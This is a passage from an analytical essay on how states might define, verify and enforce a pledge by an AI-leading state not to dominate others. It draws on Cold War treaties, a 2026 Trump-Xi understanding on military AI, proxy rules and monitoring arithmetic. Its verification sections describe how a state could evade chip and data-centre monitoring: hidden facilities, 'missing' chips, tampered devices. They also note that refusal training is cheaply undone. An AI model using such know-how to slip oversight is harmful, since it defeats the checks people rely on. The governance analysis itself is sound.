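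B would also struggle to define an unslanted answer. Its ministers might call an assistant biased for accurately describing fraud in their last election. If the pledge required neutral answers, they could cite it to demand flattering ones.

The best evidence that A's government directed the model's answers would be a written instruction, a law requiring particular answers, or testimony from the company's staff. A payment that depended on the model's answers would also be strong evidence. Without these, B could look for a sudden change in the answers on one subject soon after A's government took a position on it, especially if users in B got different answers from users elsewhere. This would be suggestive, but the company might have updated the model because the subject was in the news. A steady lean towards A's point of view would prove very little, since A's newspapers probably lean the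 same way.

Personal ties between officials and a company also would not settle whether the state is responsible for the company's conduct. Britain and Soviet Russia argued over a similar question in 1921, according to *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung*. Litvinov wrote that members of the Russian government sat on the Comintern's executive just as a Belgian and a British minister sat on the executive of a rival socialist body, and that nobody held Belgium or Britain responsible for that body. Britain answered that Lenin and Trotsky were the most prominent members of the Russian government, which also protected the Comintern and supplied it with resources. A retired official on a developer's board would be much weaker evidence of state responsibility than Lenin's role in the Comintern.

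A and B could avoid some of this by choosing a different duty. The 1933 wording is too broad for most governments to accept. It covered any organisation that received "any financial assistance" from the government, so a research grant might make A answerable for everything a developer did. A narrower promise would forbid A from ordering, paying or pressuring a developer to change its models' answers about B's politics, and would require A to publish any request it made about those answers. A could also promise to stop its companies from slanting their answers on their own initiative, as Moscow promised to stop organisations on its soil. But A would then have to police what its companies' models say about politics, which its constitution might not allow.

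## How vague pledges have led to disputes

Suppose state A promises state B that it will not use its lead in AI to seek "unfair advantage". A then offers fast visas and large research grants to forty of the sixty engineers who maintain B's national language model. Most of them accept, B's model falls behind, and B's ministries switch to A's. B says A has taken away B's ability to manage on its own. A says it welcomed talented people who wanted to come, as countries always have.

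Governments A and B can both be honest and still disagree about whether A acted unfairly. A knows its own reasons and considers them innocent, while B sees the result and finds it suspicious. Neither an investigation nor later events would settle the dispute, because the two governments already agree about what happened and disagree about what "unfair" means.

The dispute can also spread. If B responds by barring A's companies from its hospital data, B will see the ban as self-defense, while A will see it as a breach of whatever B promised in return for A's pledge. Each government ends up believing that the other has broken its promises many times and that it has kept its own.

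### Giving a promise its meaning afterwards

"Unfair advantage" is a standard, like the duty to take reasonable care at a railway crossing. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard when judging what someone has already done. Rules therefore usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because people must work out what a standard requires before they act, and the adjudicator must work it out again afterwards.

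Leaving a standard vague at first makes sense if someone will decide disputes about it. Drivers must take "reasonable care", for example, and each court ruling clarifies what that means. Suppose states A and B prohibit "unfair advantage" but appoint nobody to judge what counts. They avoid a hard negotiation in the first year, but twenty years later they may still not have agreed on a single example.

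A detailed law can still be a standard rather than a rule. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. The EU's definition of economic coercion is quite detailed, but officials weigh its five criteria only after the pressure has begun, so it works largely as a standard. This is workable for the EU because the Council votes on whether coercion has taken place.

Most agreements between states have nothing like the Council. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, and that many apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and when they do foresee a disagreement, they sometimes choose wording that each side can read as it likes. Within a country, a court can settle what the words mean, but an international tribunal can usually do so only if the governments consent.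 A government acting in good faith can therefore keep to its own reading and try to persuade the others.

This account may understate how often governments break agreements deliberately. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states keep their agreements, and they offer little beyond general observation to show that deliberate violations are rare. Some parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution failed to comply with it even though nobody disputed what it meant, so clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance. A government's interests can also affect which reading it finds convincing, and Chayes and Chayes accept that evasion and good faith are often both present.

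B gains little from knowing that A is sincere, because if A believes that it recruited the engineers fairly, it will do the same again next year.

### The Basic Principles of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union made a pledge of this kind during the Cold War. At a Moscow summit on 29 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed twelve principles for relations between their countries (American Presidency Project, *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"*). The two countries agreed to exercise restraint and do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They also recognised that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with these aims.

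The eleventh principle came close to a non-domination pledge. In it, neither country claimed any special rights or advantages in world affairs, and both recognised the sovereign equality of all states.

Almost any move in a global rivalry could count as an indirect effort to gain an advantage, because a new ally, a better missile or a successful visit to a neutral capital is a gain for one power and a loss for the other. The two governments cannot have meant the clause to cover all such moves, since that would have ended the rivalry, but they did not specify which ones it covered. The clause also did not forbid anything, since the governments only recognised that such efforts did not fit their objectives. They agreed to keep exchanging views and to set up joint commissions for their cooperation, but they appointed nobody to decide whether an act had gone too far.

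Both governments nevertheless publicly presented the principles as a serious achievement. Within days their UN ambassadors, Malik and Bush, asked the Security Council to circulate the text as an official document (*Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*).

Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, wrote in February 1973 that the clause contrasted with the long-standing American dogma of "military superiority" and "positions of strength" (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). On this reading, the United States had given up trying to stay ahead in weapons. An American official could just as easily have read the clause as a promise by Moscow to stop backing revolutions abroad. Arbatov was writing to praise the agreement, so his article is good evidence of how Moscow wanted people to understand the clause, though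 not necessarily of what Brezhnev privately expected from it.

The two governments used the phrase again in June 1973, in principles for their next round of arms talks, which are printed in the United Nations treaty series. This time they left out the words "at the expense of the other", so the text, taken literally, also covered advantages that did not harm the other side. But it dealt only with long-range nuclear weapons, and officials could at least count missiles and compare the totals.

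War broke out in the Middle East that October. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States armed Israel. Washington could accuse Moscow of seeking an advantage by arming the states that attacked. Moscow could accuse Washington of the same for helping Israel to win, and add that Egypt and Syria were trying to recover their own land. Both accusations fit the 1972 text, but each power could also defend itself under that text by saying it was only helping a friend.

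American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* reports that the Soviet Union drafted the principles and the United States accepted them without significant changes. It concludes that they obscured the conflicts of interest central to the rivalry and were bound to disappoint. That may blame the wording too much, because the two powers would have clashed over the Middle East whatever they had signed.

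But a promise can change how a government reacts to another's actions. Chayes and Chayes compare two cases in which the Soviet Union might have built a missile defence. If no treaty had forbidden it, the United States would have responded with its own defence or another suitable move. If the system had breached a treaty, the United States would have reacted with hostility in all its dealings with the Soviet Union, and cooperation would have suffered for years.

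For two suspicious governments, a pledge too vague for either to apply may be worse than no pledge, because it can provoke this kind of anger without preventing the conduct that causes it. B would have seen A's recruitment of its engineers as hard competition before the pledge, but afterward B feels betrayed and A feels falsely accused.

### Opposite accusations under the same principle

Disputes over intervention also show that both sides can appeal to the same principle. In January 2019 the Security Council met to discuss Venezuela, whose president the United States wanted to leave office. As Townley recounts, Russia accused the United States of flagrant interference in Venezuela's internal affairs. The United States answered that the meeting was about the Venezuelan people's right to direct their own internal affairs. A Russian delegate then asked how France would like it if the Council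 discussed its "yellow vest" protests.

Four months earlier, President Trump had relied on the principle when he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected foreign interference in the Western Hemisphere and in its own affairs. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because pressure on an unpopular ruler may be acceptable if the principle protects peoples, but not if it protects states. A pledge that does not specify which it protects would let A describe any campaign against B's government as a service to B's people.

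Economic pressure has produced a similar reversal. Several Arab states embargoed oil in the 1970s to punish supporters of Israel. One lawyer defended the embargo by arguing that such measures should be judged mainly by their objective. In 1992 Cuba used the same test to accuse the United States, telling the General Assembly that the new Cuban Democracy Act proved the American embargo was meant to force a change in Cuba's political system. Argentina had earlier argued that the sanctions it faced after the Falklands conflict were unlawful because the reasons were "strictly political".

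Lawyers can state a test of purpose in advance, which makes it look like a rule, but advocates here used it to excuse one embargo and condemn another. The intent clause in the 2015 cyber understanding between the United States and China had the same weakness.

### Where a radar may stand

At the 1972 summit Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars were a problem because a radar that warns of an attack may also be able to guide interceptors against it. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory, where they could detect incoming missiles but were poorly placed to help defend the interior. It therefore did not rely on what a government said its radar was for.

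This was far more exact than "unilateral advantage", but it still left room for argument. The Soviet Union put some Pechora-type radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes think one could argue either way about whether that was still the periphery. The United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

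Some observers thought the Soviet Union had used the earlier sites to test the limits of the rule, and that American silence encouraged it to go further. This is speculation, and Soviet planners may simply have wanted a radar in Siberia. But the episode suggests that an imprecise word can get its meaning from what the parties leave unchallenged. If A places one monitoring device in B's telephone exchange and B doesn't object, A can argue that the pledge also allows a second.

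For years, the United States made annual charges that the Soviet Union was violating arms control treaties. Chayes and Chayes consider all of these charges open to dispute except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The radar was supposed to be at the edge of the country, and an outsider could see from a map that it was 700 kilometres inland. Outsiders had no similarly clear way to judge whether a state had broken the Basic Principles.

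Factors other than wording also affect the comparison with the Basic Principles. A large radar takes years to build, is hard to hide from satellites, and clearly belongs to the government on whose land it stands. Advantage in world affairs has none of these features. The two governments may also have used precise terms only where they were already close to agreement. In that case, the vague text led to more disputes partly because it dealt with what they disagreed about most. The stakes differed too, since a superpower can move a radar more easily than it can abandon an ally at war.

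A non-domination pledge covers some subjects on which states can easily agree exact rules and others on which they can't. The AI-leading state, A, and another state, B, could probably agree on an exact rule about who may hold administrator passwords for B's power grid. They would find it much harder to agree on an exact limit on how far A may use its wealth to win over B's neighbours, and careful drafting would not remove the cause of this difficulty.

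### Keeping to the letter

Precise wording also causes disputes, because governments design their conduct to fit it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibited its members from imposing import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese companies agreed to limit their sales. The US government imposed no quota, although the companies could guess that refusing might have consequences. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the General Agreement.

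If A promised not to use the law to restrict B's access to AI models, it could get round that promise in the same way, by hinting to its suppliers that they should restrict access themselves.

A term that depends on intent can also let a government do openly what the other side thought it had ruled out. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, which limited long-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification by satellites and other national means. The United States then put opaque covers, which it called environmental shelters, over missile silos while it worked on them. If the covers were meant to keep out the weather, the concealment was arguably not deliberate, but Soviet analysts still could not see underneath them in satellite photographs. The two governments settled the matter in the next agreement, SALT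 II, by banning any silo shelter that impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

The ABM Treaty later led to a dispute over a technology that officials could describe in different ways. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence. Under the traditional interpretation, the treaty prohibited testing the "components" of such a system. The administration preferred a broader reading that would have allowed full development and testing, but Congress insisted on the traditional one.

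The Defense Department therefore set up a legal unit to check each planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit approved tests of devices that could not work as components, usually because the designers had limited their power or some other feature. Chayes and Chayes believe that the lawyers applied these rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had agreed to them, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the features that made a device acceptable. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the US government would have accepted the same explanation for a Soviet test.

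AI would make this problem common, since what a system can do often depends on software that outsiders cannot see. Suppose A has promised not to place any "offensive system" in B's networks, and B finds one of A's AI agents in its water utility. A says the agent can only read data, because its engineers removed the tools it would need to open a valve. B cannot confirm this without inspecting the agent, and even if it is true, A could restore the tools with an update. Defining "offensive" by a system's hidden features would therefore protect B little more than defining it by the system's purpose, which is also hidden.

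### The case for loose wording

The most obvious advantage of vague wording is that states will sign it. The United States and the Soviet Union could not have agreed in 1972 on a list of countries where each would stop competing. Chayes and Chayes note that a loose agreement can lead to more serious work on the problem, though people often dismiss it as the lowest common denominator. The principles of June 1973, which applied the general phrase to a narrower subject, are a modest example. For A and B, a broad promise might at least give B's ambassador a reason to complain before anyone has defined a breach.

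Broad wording can also last. In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, members promise to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack through self-help and mutual aid. The treaty doesn't list tanks or aircraft, and the promise has survived major changes in weapons. But its members are allies who mostly trust each other to apply it. Chayes and Chayes recommend broad standards where the parties have some confidence in whoever will interpret them, and B lacks that confidence.

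Detail can weaken a promise, too. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests filled two or three pages, while the later START treaty on nuclear weapons was the size of a telephone book. Lawyers often infer that a text that names some things excludes the rest, which makes a fixed list of forbidden acts riskier to rely on. Only a few experts may understand a very long text, and they can manipulate it.

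In *Convergent Flexibility*, the political scientist Canfil (2026) offers a way to keep some of these advantages, arguing that scholars have confused vague words with general ones. A word is vague if nobody can say where it stops applying, and general if it covers a broad class of things. In the ban on vehicles in a park, "vehicles" is general but not especially vague. If a town had instead banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the ban would not obviously have covered the first cars, which appeared the following year.

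Two treaties on chemical weapons show how new technologies affect short and detailed pledges differently. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has only about 350 words. Over five decades, states had to decide whether it covered several new technologies, and they always read it broadly. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more than 200 pages long. When novichok nerve agents emerged, members had to amend it formally to cover them, and they needed the cooperation of the state that had invented the agents.

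Canfil also ran an experiment with 450 law students and legal professionals recruited through American law schools. The experiment was part of a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. In the scenario, set in 2039, a treaty lets each country have 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and one more would break the limit. Participants had to give legal advice on whether a new satellite counted as restricted.

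He varied three things at random. The satellite either differed only slightly from earlier ones or had an unfamiliar orbit that never exactly repeated. The treaty used either specific or less precise terms. For example, the specific version described a satellite's orbit in relation to a planet's centre of mass, and the other in relation to any "gravitational centerpoint". The unfamiliar orbit depended on the combined pull of the Earth, Sun and Moon, so the specific version gave the satellite's inventor a better chance of escaping the limit. Finally, participants advised either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it.

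General terms led participants to more similar readings, even though some were advising a client who wanted permission. Their briefs suggest that this was because a general term made it natural to treat the new satellite as another example of the old kind, and because advisers wanted to keep their client from looking like a cheat.

This result is encouraging for anyone drafting a promise about AI, but it comes from a contest. A government lawyer who gives unwelcome advice may lose influence or a job, while a losing contestant only missed a prize. Judges also rewarded persuasive briefs, which may have discouraged bold arguments. The less precise treaty mixed general terms with vague ones, so the experiment did not test a purely vague text.

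If Canfil is right, A and B should avoid words such as "unfair" and "undue", and choose broad nouns with fairly clear boundaries. "A will not put malicious code in B's power grid" is too specific, since an AI system might cause a blackout by persuading an engineer to flip a switch. "A will not disrupt B's power supply by any means" covers that case and many unforeseen ones. "A will not exploit B's dependence" is also broad, but the two governments could argue endlessly about where ordinary bargaining becomes exploitation.

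Someone has to decide how even a good general term applies. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that give this power to a body set up under the treaty. The International Monetary Fund's governing body, for instance, decided that the Fund could make its loans depend on a borrower's economic performance. Other treaties put technical details in an annex that members can change by vote. A and B could keep the promise short and let a joint body add agreed examples each year, as long as A did not control the body. In its first year, that body might have to decide about the engineers.

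### The understanding of November 2026

The understanding on human control of military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen has no written text, which makes it vaguer than any of these documents. The public knows of it mainly through Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who described it to CNBC the next day.

Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in more than one way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. He may have thought of these as the same idea, but they would allow different things. The table applies each version to something an AI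 system might do with no human involved.

| What the AI system does | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots down one small drone | Not allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Picks hundreds of targets in a war already under way | Not allowed | Probably not allowed | Probably allowed |
| Starts a missile attack on another country | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

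The meaning of "involved" is just as uncertain. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute because software recommends them is involved in some sense, but she has decided very little. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

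Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators could use such scenarios to ask whether both governments would call each one a breach.

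It is also unclear whether China would accept Bessent's account. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted words do not mention the military, and could refer to weapons, to the general danger of people losing control of AI, or to both. Xi may have said more in private, and Bessent may have reported it accurately, but outsiders cannot check this without a joint text.

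Two years earlier, in November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point. That statement did not define human control or provide for inspections either, but it concerned a single decision that both governments can recognise, and each published its own written account.

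The 2026 understanding covers far more, perhaps everything an army does with AI, so it could matter more, but it also leaves more to argue about. If China fielded drones that chose their own targets, an American official could object that fielding them violated what Xi had agreed to in Shenzhen. A Chinese official could reply that a human had launched the drones and that Xi had promised nothing more than that.

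## Whether other states could monitor a precise definition

The Shenzhen understanding gives outsiders almost nothing to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets aside agreements that concern only what a government believes or intends, because another state cannot observe either. To check state A's promise not to seek dominance over state B, for example, B would have to know what A's ministers want. States can check rules about where particular objects may be. If A promises to keep its servers out of B's defence ministry, B can inspect the building.

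The promise about servers is a proxy rule, a rule about something observable that stands in for a purpose nobody can observe. The ABM Treaty relied partly on such a rule when it required countries to put early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, though officials still had to judge which radars were for early warning.

Patell and Guest use weapons with built-in locks to show why narrow rules are easier to monitor. Suppose a missile's software lets it fire only if its owner has been attacked. The software must determine whether an attack has happened and whether the sensor data is genuine. The owner might fake an attack to unlock the missile, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Each government negotiating the criteria would also have a reason to propose conditions it secretly knew how to manipulate.

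Now suppose the software disables the missile whenever it enters a particular country's airspace. The software then only has to determine where the missile is. Patell and Guest think governments could agree on such a rule more easily and that cheating would be harder, though someone might still feed the missile a false position.

Like any proxy rule, the simpler rule forbids some innocent conduct and permits some harmful conduct. The owner could not use the missile to retaliate against a real attack from that country, but could still use it to start a war with a different one.

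Proxy rules can also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the training of any AI model that takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Inspectors could check this number much more easily than a model's danger. But the researchers admit that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and that better methods will make models trained below the limit more capable each year.

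### An illustrative definition

The definition below, which no government has proposed, is the author's illustration of how A and B might replace "we will not dominate you" with four proxy rules.

In peacetime, A breaks its promise to B if A's government, or anyone acting on its instructions or under its control, does any of the following:

1. It tells B that it will impose a cost or withdraw a benefit unless B changes a decision on an agreed list. The list might include votes in international bodies, military alliances, the choice of telecoms suppliers and the right to mine B's minerals.
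2. It cuts off or degrades AI models, cloud services or chip supplies that B already receives without 180 days' written notice, unless it has a reason on an agreed list, such as unpaid bills or a dangerous security flaw.
3. It disrupts, by any means, a system on an agreed list, such as B's power grid, water supply, hospitals or voting machines.
4. It tries to influence B's voters in the six months before a national election while hiding its role.

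Each rule also needs a safe harbour, meaning conduct that the parties agree in advance will not count as a breach.

| Rule | What monitors could see | Likely false alarm | Easiest evasion | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demands over listed decisions | A letter, recording or set of minutes that ties a cost to the decision | An ambassador mentions that A's parliament will be angry | A businessman close to A's government passes on a hint | Offering to change one trade measure in return for another |
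| No cut-off without notice | The service stops or its test scores fall, and B has received no notice | A fire closes a data centre | A lets the contract expire or orders a price rise | A suspension of up to 30 days for a reported security flaw, on the same terms for A's own users |
| No disruption of listed systems | An outage, with code or logs that lead to A's agencies | A supplier in A issues a faulty update | A gains access and waits, or secretly hires criminals | Maintenance that B approved in writing |
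| No covert election campaign | Payments, accounts or servers that lead to A's agencies | A's citizens campaign on their own initiative | A starts seven months before the vote | Speeches, broadcasts and advertisements that carry A's name |

The rule on cut-offs is the easiest to monitor, because B would know it had been cut off and could show that it had received no notice. Harack and colleagues consider some promises, such as one to deliver a shipment of chips, so easy to check that they need no special system. But they warn that the sender might have secretly altered the chips.

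B would also hear any demand that A made, but it would have to convince other governments that the conversation took place. In the dispute over Starlink in Ukraine, the accusation rested on three unnamed sources, and Elon Musk called it false. B would have better evidence if the pledge let both governments record their meetings.

Most of the evidence of disruption or covert campaigning would be inside A. B could see that its grid had failed but not who had given the order, and victims of cyber operations sometimes take years to name the attacker.

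The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how the second rule would work. If the United States had given this pledge, most of the suspension would have fallen within the safe harbour. The government acted on a reported security flaw, it lifted the last controls after 18 days, and Americans also lost access for the first two weeks. But it then let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again while allies waited, so those last few days would have been a breach. Nobody would have had to prove that Washington wanted to dominate anyone. Because a breach of this kind doesn't require proof of intent, it should probably lead to a complaint rather than sanctions.

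The four rules leave out a great deal. They do not stop A's companies from driving B's medicine makers out of business or help a foreign minister who votes with A because she fears what would happen otherwise. They cover only part of the coercion reading and very little of the capacity reading.

Safe harbours make monitoring easier because they give A a reason to act in the open. If A's embassy puts its name on an advertisement, B's investigators can ignore it and look for unsigned ones. But a harbour that is too wide becomes the easiest way to cheat. If A could suspend a service for any "security reason", its officials would always find one. The harbour in the table is narrower, because the flaw must be on record, the suspension must end within a month, and A's own users must lose the service too. The last condition would discourage A from using a suspension to punish B, since it would also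 harm A's own hospitals.

### How often an accusation would be right

Suppose that over several years B's monitors examine 1,000 suspicious episodes, such as outages, price rises and blunt remarks by ambassadors, and that 50 of these episodes are real breaches. The monitors flag 80% of the breaches and 10% of the innocent episodes. They make 40 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of their accusations are right.

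Innocent episodes outnumber breaches by 19 to one, so mistaking even a small share of them for breaches produces many false accusations. This is why the figure seems low for monitors who catch four breaches in five.

The table uses invented numbers to compare these monitors with two other groups. One group applies a vague rule, so it flags 30% of innocent episodes. The other applies a narrow rule, which catches only 60% of breaches but flags only 2% of innocent episodes.

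| Rule | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are right | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately clear | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| Vague | 40 | 285 | 12% | 10 |
| Narrow | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 |

Under the vague rule, A could truthfully say that about seven in eight of B's accusations are false, and other governments would soon stop listening to B. The narrow rule makes B's accusations worth hearing, but B misses twice as many breaches as under the vague one.

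These results depend heavily on how common breaches are. If only 1% of the episodes were breaches, the narrow rule would produce six correct accusations and about 20 false ones, so even its accusations would be right less than a quarter of the time. This problem would be worst for B if A usually kept its word.

A would also adapt to the rule. A government that knows exactly what the monitors look for can choose a method they will miss, such as starting an election campaign a month before the period begins. If this halved the number of breaches the narrow rule caught, B would make 15 correct accusations and 19 false ones. The parties would therefore have to revise their lists regularly.

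B can improve its record by not treating every flag as an accusation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The state with suspicions first asks for clarification. It can then investigate the facility or organisation in question more closely, and after that ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some of its AI computers during the inquiry.

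Suppose B follows up every flag with a closer investigation that confirms 80% of real breaches and wrongly confirms 10% of innocent episodes. If the investigation's errors are unrelated to the first check's, the broader, moderately clear rule would leave 32 correct accusations and about 10 false ones, so 77% would be right. The narrow rule would leave 24 correct and about two false, so 93% would be right. B might therefore use the broader rule to decide when to ask questions and the narrower one to decide when to accuse. This would take more work, since the broader rule would require 135 investigations and the narrower one only 49. The two checks may also share errors. For example, if A's rival planted forged logs in B's grid, a second look at the same logs would not help.

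Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty when the evidence remains ambiguous, so that a state cannot combine many doubtful acts into one serious violation. This would help B against a slow campaign that adds up to a composite breach. But it would mean knowingly punishing A for some things it had not done, and A would have to accept that before signing.

### What a breach would have to cost

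Even a correct accusation will not restrain A unless it has consequences. Patell and Guest model this problem as a game between two states, A and B. State A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, in which case it gains V<sub>D</sub>. B does not know which. A makes a promise and loses an amount m if it breaks the promise. B then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

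An aggressive A gets V<sub>D</sub> − m if it uses its advantage and zero if it holds back. It will keep its promise only if V<sub>D</sub> ≤ m, meaning that the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. When this condition holds, both kinds of A make the promise and keep it. So B cannot tell from A's signature which kind of state it is dealing with, and B's safety depends entirely on the penalty.

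In this model, A always incurs the penalty if it breaks its promise, but in practice others have to recognise the breach first. If they do so with probability q, the expected penalty falls to q × m, and A keeps its promise only if V<sub>D</sub> ≤ q × m. Suppose domination is worth 100 to A and the penalty is 150. If others are certain to recognise a breach, A keeps its promise. If they recognise 80% of breaches, the expected penalty is 120 and A still keeps it. If they recognise only 60%, the expected penalty is 90 and A breaks it. The full penalty would then have to rise to about 167 for A to keep its promise.

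These figures leave out that other governments must believe B before they will punish A. Suppose they act on B's accusations only as often as accusations under that rule are usually right. With the moderately clear rule, the chance that A is punished for a breach is then 80% of 30%, or about 24%, and the penalty would have to be about 420. With the narrow rule, the chance is about 37%, and a penalty of about 270 would be enough. With the vague rule, it is about 10%, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. The narrow rule now restrains A best, although it catches the fewest breaches.

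False accusations also weaken the promise. If B accuses A every few months whatever A does, A has less to gain from behaving well.

Monitoring does not help if A does not fear the penalty, and Patell and Guest warn that a state with a decisive advantage might not. If A's growth made a penalty of 150 feel like 15, A would break a promise for a gain of 100 even if every other state could see it. They suggest, speculatively, that A could deposit things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or increase its deposit as its economy grew.

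By the same arithmetic, promises about smaller matters are easier to enforce. Forcing B to change one vote may be worth only 5 to A. Even a penalty that felt like a loss of 15 to A, with a 37% chance of being imposed, would then be just enough to restrain it. A pledge might therefore prevent everyday bullying but not conquest, which is the main concern under the survival reading.

B also has to consider that A may change. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. If B would lose c in a preventive war and V<sub>B</sub> under domination, it should refrain from war only if p ≤ c / V<sub>B</sub>. If those losses are 20 and 100, B can tolerate at most a 20% chance that A will change. Even an excellent record from B's monitors would not show that the chance was that low.

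### Whether states can check how AI is used

Some American officials doubt that AI commitments can be monitored. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that Soviet promises about nuclear weapons could be verified, but that nobody could verify whether China was honouring an agreement on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026). Five months earlier, Harack had argued in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

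Which of them is right depends on the commitment. In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years' work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
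| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sacks was talking about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, which would mean regulating what happens in data centres. On this estimate, he was right about the present but too pessimistic about the future if governments are willing to pay for the equipment. He gave no reason to think the problem is permanent. Harack and colleagues say their forecast depends on political will, which may be harder to find than engineers.

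According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that a state is using its declared AI chips as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. Inspectors could draw on six kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Governments could start using these three with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get round the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress.

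Other states would have to trust the chip-monitoring processors that Aarne and Petrie describe before relying on their reports. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one, and that the device would lock if the two processors gave different results, so neither bloc could cheat by using a hidden flaw in its own processor. A country outside both blocs, such as B, could also trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not working together.

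Inspectors would also have to look for tampering, and they would be much less likely to catch small violations. Suppose they take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a state has tampered with 1,000 devices, there is a 63% chance that the inspectors will pick at least one of them. If it has tampered with only 100, the chance falls to about 10%.

### Hidden systems

According to Patell and Guest, if A promised that its AI could not be used to trample others, its rivals would have to believe both that the AI systems they know about lack either the ability or the tendency to help with trampling, and that there are no powerful systems they do not know about.

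The first claim is hard to prove because people with access to a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A would have to show that its model was safe when inspectors tested it and that nobody had changed it since.

Finding hidden computers may be even harder, because inspectors cannot search every building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that this is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations need less computing power. Current methods can find a large data centre, but may not find a room with a single rack of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether other states could detect an underwater data centre.

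Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might also let some of its chips "go missing" and move them to a secret site. The claim that they were lost would be believable only because some chips really do disappear, so better record-keeping everywhere would make it less believable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the computers inside. The proposal does not cover undeclared computers, since inspectors can only monitor a link they know about.

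Hidden capacity matters even more for a non-domination pledge than for a limit on training. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They explain that a much lower threshold would intrude on ordinary consumers, because 100 high-end gaming processors have as much computing power as 33 of the H100 chips used in data centres. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but using one to write false news stories for B's voters probably takes very few. A could therefore run the campaign from an office while complying with every limit on large projects.

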